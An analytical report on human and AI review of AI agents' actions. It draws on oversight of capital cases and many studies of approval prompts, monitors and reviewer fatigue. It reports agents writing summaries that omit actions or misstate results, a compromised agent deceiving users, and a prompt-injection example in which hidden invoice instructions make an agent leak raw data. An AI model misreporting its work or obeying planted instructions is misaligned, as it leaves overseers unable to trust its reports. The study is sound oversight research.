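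In these experiments, later edits came one at a time, on small files and databases made for the purpose, so the results can't show how often undo fails in ordinary use. Simultaneous edits would probably make it fail more often. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that anyone who claims an action is restorable test the exact recovery method, including whether it preserves later work. Lemkin's experience also supports testing, since only trying the rollback showed that the agent's statement about it was wrong.

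Someone also has to know that an action needs to be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports tests in which agents had incomplete information from their tools. The agents were more likely to go ahead when the action was reversible. In one version of the test, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs where they went ahead. The "act, then notify" policy for R1 needs software that sends the notice automatically, because the agent may not mention the problem.

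### How common irreversible actions are

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best estimate of how often AI agents take irreversible actions. It covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API. About 0.8% of them appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic used its own AI model, Claude, to classify the calls, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying data by hand. Some of the calls may have been simulations or safety tests with no real effects. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, which often involves long series of file edits, and this makes the share of irreversible calls lower than it would be in a count of whole tasks.

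A small share of calls can still affect a large share of tasks. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call. In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in jobs such as customer service, so many programming tasks would have none, while an email agent might make one every few minutes.

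The registry's figure of 21% for R4 is much higher because it counts each available tool once, however often agents use it. In the ordinary recorded runs, the session guard would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls (22%), but that figure includes R2 and R3 actions and comes from benchmarks with many bookings, refunds and account changes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* measures the share of known failures that the people affected could not put right. It found 42 such cases out of 695 (6%), including one in which a chatbot gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and the company refused to correct it.

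Agents are also gaining more tools that can change things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 public tools and estimates their use from download figures. Tools that act, for example by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein notes that agents in live use have already mistakenly deleted databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Most of the tools that act support medium-stakes work such as editing files, so the share of irreversible actions may not have risen as fast.

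Nobody seems to have repeated Anthropic's measurement since February 2026. Anthropic could not reliably link separate calls into sessions, so its 0.8% figure leaves out permanent effects that several reversible calls produce together.

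## What human and AI reviewers catch when an agent asks for approval

At an approval point, the reviewer usually sees a prompt describing the agent's next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that resembles the online shop's. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions from an attacker, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the prompt looks wrong, because the auditor is an approved recipient, the agent may send files and the file name is ordinary. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know what the user asked for and what went into the file.

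### What the prompt shows

Hossain and colleagues tested how much that information helps. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests to decide on, six of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Catch rate | False alarms | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action, such as the file and recipient | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
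| Also the user's instructions and a log of every earlier step | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The fourth screen had the same facts as the third, but showed in one place that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. People decided faster with it. They may also have caught more, but with only 20 people per screen, that difference could be due to chance.

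Showing more evidence slows review. At these speeds, 1,000 requests would take about four and a half hours with the short description and more than nine with the fourth screen. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of bad requests in ordinary work, because half of the requests in the experiment were bad and participants had good reason to stay alert.

Many real approval prompts resemble the weakest screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One example is a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which doesn't show what is in the script.

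A reviewer may also need more choices than yes and no. If someone at the shop refuses the email to the courier, the refusal alone doesn't show whether the agent had the wrong customer or should never email customer data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends distinguishing refusal of one action from refusal of a whole approach, and making it clearer whether an action can be undone. When Claude Code's automatic check refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts a person for approval.

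### When the agent writes the summary

Reviewers often learn what an agent has done from a report the agent wrote itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with automatic logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. Sessions averaged about 65 actions, and the reports mentioned about one in eleven. The reports were no more complete for sessions that later needed human correction. As an agent's actions departed from its original plan, its report also drifted towards that plan.

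About 0.3% of the logged actions matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A reviewer would want to know about those, though a summary can leave out routine actions like reading files. A language model did part of the matching between reports and logs. In a hand check, it accepted agents' claims much more often than a person did, so the reports' true coverage may be even lower.

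A reviewer can also believe a summary that is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser. One participant believed the agent's report that it had added three items to a food order, but the cart contained only two.

A reviewer who relies on the agent's report is in much the same position as the Harris County judges who signed findings that prosecutors had written. The automatic log is better evidence because the agent doesn't write it.

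### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A plan covers a whole task, and people can judge it against what they want without decoding a command.

A 97% approval rate, like a court's reversal rate, doesn't by itself show how careful the reviewers are. If 99% of requests are harmless, for example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

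Other figures do suggest that people get tired of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts, but they still supervise. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to 9%. Watching and interrupting may work well for file edits, which people can reverse. It is much less useful for the shop's email, because the courier may receive it before anyone reacts.

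### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that Anthropic was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring.

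Human reviewers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Claude Code's automatic check, an AI classifier, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason, although people who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt more often.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If both had reviewed every command and either could refuse it, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

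Anthropic sells the product and published these results when it made the automatic check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. People might be more careful with their own files, but that seems unlikely to turn a 13.6% catch rate into a good one.

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment caught 45% of bad requests even with the weakest screen. Half of the requests they saw were bad, and reviewing was their only job, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command while doing other work. Either difference could explain much of the gap, and the requests differed too. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give people the same requests and the same job and vary only the share of requests that were bad. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying that share in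 future studies.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and people who approve actions manually may do different work.

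### Setting rules in advance

Letting people decide in advance what an agent may do can reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people with no software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

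Some participants approved every action themselves. For others, an AI model allowed the actions it classified as safe and referred the rest to them. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things.

| How permission worked | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
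|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 60% | 40% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| AI model refers some actions | 54% | 46% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules first | 40% | 67% | 11 | 129 seconds |

The people who set their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. They may have felt that setting the rules had already protected them, but the study can't show this. Selection doesn't explain the low rate, because the 40% includes actions that "never" rules blocked automatically. However, Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so assignment wasn't fully random.

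The AI model referred all seven overreaching actions to a person, and people then approved nearly half of them. Under an agreement rule like this one, an action is stopped only if both reviewers object, so even a perfect first reviewer can't prevent an error that an inattentive second reviewer approves.

Not every approval was a mistake, because "overreach" here means going beyond the assigned task, which a user is free to accept. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Only 35% let it read private messages. Still, participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, so they can't have thought about most of them for long.

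### Faster and more confident, but not more accurate

Better displays of an agent's work don't always lead to better decisions. The participants who used Magentic-UI often got wrong results, including in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Many found the agent's step-by-step record too long and repetitive to check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a further study of 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

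Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Judging whether the process was reasonable is a poor way to catch the shop's mistake, because every step looks reasonable unless the reviewer checks which customer it was.

Watching an agent sometimes helps. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, but they also concentrated on the agent's actions and noticed less of the rest of the page. People supervising this way may catch visibly odd behaviour but miss errors that look normal. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them.

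### What an AI reviewer sees

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's catch rate didn't fall as sessions got longer, but an AI reviewer can still be misled by what it reads. Anthropic therefore shows the classifier only what the user wrote and the commands the agent proposes to run. It removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and it removes the results that tools return because attackers can plant instructions there.

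Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest bad actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for.

Leaving out tool results also removes information a reviewer may need. If an agent asks to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. The shop's error poses a similar problem. An AI reviewer might see the complaint and the number of the record the agent opened, but not whose record it was.

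Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had let through and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up" a set of code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment tested quick decisions at routine prompts, so it neither contradicts that advice nor shows how well careful review works.

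When one agent gives a task to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a reviewer who sees only the second agent's session will think the user authorised everything. Anthropic's classifier therefore also checks the task at the handover, while the user's real request is still visible.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

A company could add more AI reviewers, but they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

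Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, r, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine models with r = 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth less than 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but those people disagreed on many of the sentence pairs, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings.

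Other tasks give different amounts of overlap:

| Task | Models | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Judging pairs of sentences (Kohli) | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 |
| Checking labels for online shop products (*SynthAVE* (2026)) | 21 versions of AI judges | 0.53 within a model family, 0.34 between families |
| Forecasting (*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026)) | 3 models from 3 developers | 0.77 |

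For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Models may share more errors because they learn from much of the same text.

The *SynthAVE* figures show roughly what a company gains by choosing its second reviewer from another model family. If each reviewer misses 20% of wrong actions, two from the same family would both miss about 12.5%, and two from different families about 9.4%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 4%. The correlations behind these estimates come from judging product labels, so they are only a rough guide to how reviewers would judge an agent's actions.

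The errors of an agent and its AI reviewer may overlap more as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that harder questions explain little of the trend. A pair of better models may still let fewer bad actions through, because each makes fewer errors, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that an action is safe.

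### What a different model adds

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one AI model had written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4, from another developer, together found 56.7%.

The apparent benefit of using a different model may only reflect that GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and a weaker model from a third developer did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. A company that adds a different model should therefore choose one that is also good at the task. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Song's records for the original model's reviews were incomplete, and he excluded one set because he couldn't confirm where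 it came from.

### Why teams of agents miss safety problems

AI agents can also fail to act on a problem because each has only part of the job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

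With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a company can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing a team on a different task.

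The researchers had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Programmers tended to stay within their own part of the work, even when they saw a problem that a single agent would have fixed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. They point out that people often want an agent to stay within its assigned task.

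The table shows how much several changes raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team. The last column gives the gain that remains after the researchers adjust for testing, noticing and fixing. If the remaining gain is close to zero, those three behaviours explain most of the improvement.

| Change | Gain in cases caught | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for the whole team | 13 points | 3 points |
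| Written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 points | 12 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points | 4 points |

The gain from group chat could be due to chance. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were specialists, fellow programmers or the manager, even when the researchers told reviewers to test the whole system for safety. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety didn't reliably help either.

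Unlike the reviewers, the safety lead was responsible for the finished system and could change any file, whoever had written it. The specification seems to have made each programmer more cautious, which may be why the two changes worked best together. At the shop, the equivalent of a safety lead would be one reviewer who is responsible for making sure the complaint, the record and the email all concern the same customer, and who can stop any step.

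The study tested only Anthropic's models, and the three behaviours explained the gap much less well in the recommender task. Catching more sepsis cases also meant spending more on treatment, so the teams were making a different choice from the single agents, which isn't quite the same as missing an error. But the study shows that adding reviewers may do little if none of them is in charge of the whole result.

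### Checks that don't depend on judgment

Software can catch some errors without a reviewer's judgment. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes criticism by the same model or another model from checks by a tool such as a calculator or a set of software tests. Such a tool gives the same result for the same input, and no argument can change it. If the customer's complaint includes an order number, a simple program could compare it with the one in the record the agent opened and stop the email if they don't match.

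Hossain and colleagues built a more general check of this kind. Their program records each action, tracks which files came from which data, and compares the next action with the user's restrictions, all without calling a language model. They tested it on two small AI models in 240 runs with planted attacks. Harmful actions went through in 110 runs without the program and in 13 with it. In 240 ordinary runs, the number of completed tasks fell only from 214 to 206.

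The check depends heavily on the information it gets. It normally caught 86% of violations that developed over several steps, but only 38% without the user's restrictions, 20% without the history of earlier steps, and 64% when some of the agent's actions went unrecorded. Somebody also has to state the restrictions in a form that the program can apply, which is fairly easy for "summary totals only" but hard for "don't send anything the customer would mind".

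The program can also answer "unknown" when it lacks evidence, and Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person with an explanation of what is missing. In a separate test with 120 harmful and 120 harmless actions, it flagged 107 of the harmful ones, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also returned "unknown" for two harmless actions, so six of the eight unknown cases were harmful. A reviewer who saw only those eight would have good reason to look closely at each one. But if only one action in a hundred were harmful, then at the same rates harmful cases would again be rare among those she reviewed, with about 33 harmless cases for every harmful one.

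## Which findings from capital cases carry over to AI agents

A judge reading a trial record and an employee approving an agent's email do different work, so we need a reason to think a finding about courts also holds for agents. Five findings from capital cases look useful. They concern fresh review, who writes the summary, late discoveries, neglected errors and new evidence.

### Fresh review

Courts that adopted an earlier court's findings added little protection, which suggests that a review stage helps only if the reviewer examines the facts independently. For this to apply to agents, reviewers must be able to get evidence the agent didn't select, and they must know how to judge it.

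A child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows that human reviewers can catch some of a computer's errors. Its call workers decide whether to send someone to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county began showing them a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20, and discovered only later that a fault had made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the workers' decisions with the scores they should have seen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers ordered an investigation in almost 60% of the cases where it was too low, and in about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers were right.

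The workers could hear the caller and search the county's records themselves. They were less successful at disregarding scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases in which a faulty score wrongly made investigation mandatory unless a supervisor agreed otherwise.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of how judges should review government decisions made with AI. It argues that judges lack the expertise to decide the underlying questions again, and should instead check whether the agency properly tested and documented its system, an approach it calls "deference to audit". A company could likewise audit its agent thoroughly and then not review its individual actions.

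An audit might show that the online shop's agent opens the wrong record for one in every 500 complaints, but not which complaints it will get wrong. An audit may be enough for address edits, which the shop can reverse, but a person or program has to check each email to the courier. The check needn't repeat the whole decision, since a program that compares two order numbers uses evidence the agent ignored. So "only if it looks at the facts afresh" is too strong, because a stage can add protection if it uses information, or addresses a question, that the earlier steps left out.

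### Who writes the summary

Harris County's experience suggests that the party under review shouldn't write the reviewer's findings. An agent may not want to win as prosecutors do, but its account can still mislead the reviewer. If it has opened the wrong customer's record, its summary will probably name the wrong customer too.

A reviewer who gets 65 log entries and no explanation may understand less than one who gets a slightly misleading paragraph, which is the best argument for letting the agent write the summary. Software can instead arrange the logged facts for her, as in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and she can read the agent's explanation after checking them. The lesson therefore carries over wherever an independent record exists. If the agent's account is the only record, the reviewer can check whether it makes sense but not whether it is true.

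### What late discoveries show

Federal judges overturned 40% of the death sentences they reviewed, after two sets of state courts had let them stand. If a late stage of review still finds many errors that earlier reviewers could have found, the earlier stages may not be working well.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. The program sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many people rarely checked, then began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in *Humans in the Loop* that a later audit found 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the reviewers helped, but a 44% error rate after human review is alarming regardless.

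However, a late stage that finds few errors isn't necessarily good news, as Virginia's low reversal rate showed. The same problem could affect the proposal in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) to relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. If a company measures reliability by how rarely reviewers refuse an action, careless reviewers will make an agent look ready for more freedom.

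### Errors nobody looks for

Innocent prisoners were seldom exonerated once they no longer faced execution, partly because few people were still looking for errors in their cases. An AI agent's reversible mistakes could also go uncorrected because few people look for them.

Some of these mistakes are easier to find than a wrongful conviction because customers complain. But the woman whose address the shop's agent changed by mistake may not find out until her next parcel goes to a stranger. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that every action have an identifier, so that people outside the company can challenge the action without access to an employee's software.

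Waiting for complaints is still a poor substitute for checking an AI agent's actions directly. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that a right to human review after an automated decision relies on the person already harmed to request it. Many people don't know they have the right or can't afford to use it, and the harm continues while they wait. The finding from capital cases therefore carries over unless someone at the company also checks a share of the reversible actions.

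### Time and new evidence

Most death row exonerations depended on evidence that earlier courts hadn't seen, and that evidence often took decades to emerge. Rereading the trial record seldom helped. The need for new evidence carries over to AI agents better than the need for time. Lawyers waited years for a witness to recant or for access to a prosecutor's file, but a shop that uses an agent can check an order number in seconds. It needs to wait only when the evidence has to come from someone else, such as the customer.

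Waiting can also do harm. A bank that holds back a fraud alert for a day may lose the money, and evidence can deteriorate, as the knife did in Marcellus Williams's case. Crootof and colleagues still count slowness among the benefits of involving a person. Requiring someone to approve every trade, for instance, would remove some of the danger of high-frequency trading, along with much of its advantage. As with delayed emails, though, the extra time exposes a mistake only if someone uses it to check.

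### Agents' mistakes are easier to measure

A company can test the people who review its agents by slipping invented cases with deliberate flaws into their workload, which nobody can do to a judge with an invented murder case. The company can also save a copy of its data and use it to test what an action would have done.

Planted errors even allow an estimate of how many real ones get through:

real errors that reached the reviewer ≈ real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

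Suppose the shop plants 50 emails about the wrong customer among a month's approval requests, and the reviewer stops 20 of them, or 40%. If she also stops 8 real errors, about 20 real errors probably reached her and about 12 got through. The shop's software has to hold back the planted emails that she approves.

The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the reviewer catches only 20% of real errors, about 40 reached her and she missed about 32. Test designers may also overlook the mistakes that matter most, such as confusing two customers with the same surname.

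This difference from the courts makes late discoveries much more informative, because a company can find out whether a review stage that catches few errors is missing them or has few to catch. Companies can also test the other lessons themselves. The shop could give some reviewers the agent's summary and others an independent record, plant the same errors for both groups and compare the results. Some questions would remain open, because people disagree about which actions go too far, and a test on saved data can't show how an outsider would have reacted.

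### Agents act faster and far more often

Federal courts took up to two decades to decide 151 habeas cases from Texas's death row, while a busy agent can take that many actions in an hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each action in a long task as "impossible by construction". Reviewing overall results instead takes much less work, but reviewers then find harm to individuals late. Companies can also have the agent ask for approval less often, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has settled how often it should ask. If it asks too rarely, it may take an irreversible step before its first request.

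Fresh review by a person can therefore cover only a small share of an agent's actions. Software can make narrower checks on the rest. The volume of actions also makes neglected errors more likely, since no one will re-examine most reversible actions.

Late discoveries, on the other hand, are more useful with an AI agent than in capital cases. The same model and instructions handle every complaint, so a mistake in one case has probably happened in others. In capital cases, a defence lawyer who fails to investigate usually harms one client at a time. The nearest equivalent to an agent's repeated mistake is a defective law, since courts can overturn every death sentence imposed under it. When the shop discovers one email about the wrong customer, it should search for others that the agent sent in similar circumstances.

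### Finality, elections and legal error

Finality and respect for state courts give judges reasons to defer to earlier decisions, but those reasons don't apply to reviewing an AI agent's decisions. A company may want to save reviewers' time, but it has little reason to let a decision stand just because the agent has already made it.

Many American states also elect their judges, and a judge who overturns a death sentence may lose votes. If that explains much of the signing in Harris County, the figures there overstate how readily an employee would accept an agent's account. But nurses rarely made independent checks even though they didn't have to face voters. Mammogram readers didn't either, and they agreed more often with a recall decision when they could see it. Employees also face pressure from deadlines and from managers who bought the agent to save time. Judicial elections don't weaken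 the case against agent-written summaries, because even an independent reviewer can't correct for facts the summary leaves out.

Most capital reversals concern the sentence or a legal rule, not whether the prisoner committed the crime. Steiker and Steiker (2012) explain in *Entrenchment and/or Destabilization?* that the main focus of capital trials has also moved from guilt to punishment. Reversal rates are therefore a poor measure of how often earlier courts missed an innocent person, which weakens the lesson about late discoveries.

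An agent would make an error comparable to a legal one if it sent a correct email without the approval that company rules require. The shop should count this separately from an email about the wrong customer, since a rise in one may not indicate anything about the other. The lessons about neglected errors and new evidence are less affected by this problem because they come from exonerations, although there are far fewer exonerations than reversals.

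### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Even if a company applied all these lessons, having a reviewer could lead people to accept an agent they would otherwise reject. Green makes this argument about governments. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining it precisely.

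Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies require of them. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people the software recommended releasing. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer sometimes makes people trust wrong answers more.

Requiring oversight that doesn't work can do harm by giving officials false confidence in a bad system. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias but allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that using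 the scores is pointless if they aren't allowed to change any sentence, and that the court's worries still apply if they do change sentences.

He adds that oversight moves the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A company could likewise promise that a person approves every risky action an agent takes, then blame that person for a mistake the approval screen didn't show.

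In 1995, the law professors Carol and Jordan Steiker made a similar argument about executions. They wrote that the Supreme Court's complicated rules for capital cases did little to make death sentences less arbitrary, but reassured people that judges had the death penalty under control. They thought this reassurance partly explained the rise in executions in the 1990s.

By 2012 Steiker and Steiker had partly changed their minds. They concluded that the same rules had contributed to the sharp fall in death sentences and executions since 2000, by making capital cases slow and expensive and by helping to create a specialised group of defence lawyers. Nobody can test this interpretation of history directly, but it suggests that safeguards can reassure people at first and become a real constraint later. That change took decades and depended on lawyers whose job was to fight for each prisoner,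 and nobody has that job for the customer whose details the shop sends to a courier.

### Replies to Green

The Allegheny County study is the most direct counterexample, since call workers there corrected many of the software's mistakes. Green cites it as an exception to the general pattern of failed oversight. This exception matters because it shows that oversight doesn't have to fail, and because those workers had independent evidence that many reviewers of AI agents lack.

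Crootof and colleagues reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. They list nine roles, including stopping a system in an emergency, giving reasons for a decision, treating the people affected with dignity, and taking responsibility. A reviewer who catches few errors might still help a customer who wants an explanation. But Crootof and colleagues also suspect that many systems include a person mainly to show that someone has done something about the risk. They want lawmakers to specify the person's role and to regulate the whole system, including its design, staffing and training.

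Green is concerned about blame. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit another ship and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station was steering, partly because the display showed it in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise argues that the law should take account of what a reviewer could actually have prevented.

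Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively, rather than simply remove people and let the software decide. Agencies would test this first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the algorithm, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. He also accepts that better design can help, for example by asking people for a preliminary answer before they see the algorithm's. This is close to what Crootof and colleagues propose. Green and defenders of oversight still disagree mainly about systems that Green thinks governments shouldn't use at all, such as police facial recognition. Better reviewers would make those systems more accurate and therefore harder to oppose.

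For most actions in this comparison, such as refunds and emails, the objection about accuracy matters more than the objection in principle. Companies can answer it by measuring what their reviewers catch. The law doesn't yet require quite that. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that this duty will be hard to enforce, and Green cites research in which training reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

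Good results from human review may also fade over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that people stay competent to oversee a task by practising it, and that AI is now doing the work that gave them practice. Allegheny County's call workers had learned to judge calls before the risk score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired afterwards would do as well, and the same question applies to employees who have approved an agent's emails but never written any themselves.

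## Setting the amount of review by reversibility

A company that has measured what its reviewers catch still has to decide which actions they should review. Reversibility matters, but so do the size of the possible loss, the chance of a mistake and the disruption from interrupting work that was fine. A short formula can combine these four factors.

### When review before an action is worth its cost

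When an action goes ahead without review, the expected loss is p × (L − R). Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if the mistake stands, and R is whatever part of L the company recovers afterwards, for example by restoring a record or getting money back.

A reviewer who catches a share d of wrong actions prevents p × d × (L − R) of that loss. Each review costs c, which covers her time and the delay. She also stops a share f of the right actions, and each time the company loses B, the value of the action she blocked. Review before the action is therefore worthwhile when:

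p × d × (L − R) > c + (1 − p) × f × B

Suppose one in 500 actions proposed by the online shop's agent is wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones but also blocks 2% of the right ones. She spends three minutes on each action at $30 an hour, which is $1.50, and blocking a right action costs the shop $5. Review therefore costs about $1.60 per action on average, so it is worthwhile if a wrong action would lose the shop more than about $1,000 that it can't recover.

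| Action | L | R | Expected loss that review prevents | Worth $1.60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a customer's details to the courier | $5,000 | $0 | $8.00 | Yes |
| Refund $180 | $180 | $90 | $0.14 | No |
| Delete old records, and someone notices a mistake within 30 days | $20,000 | $19,900 | $0.16 | No |
| Delete old records, and nobody notices in time | $20,000 | $0 | $32.00 | Yes |

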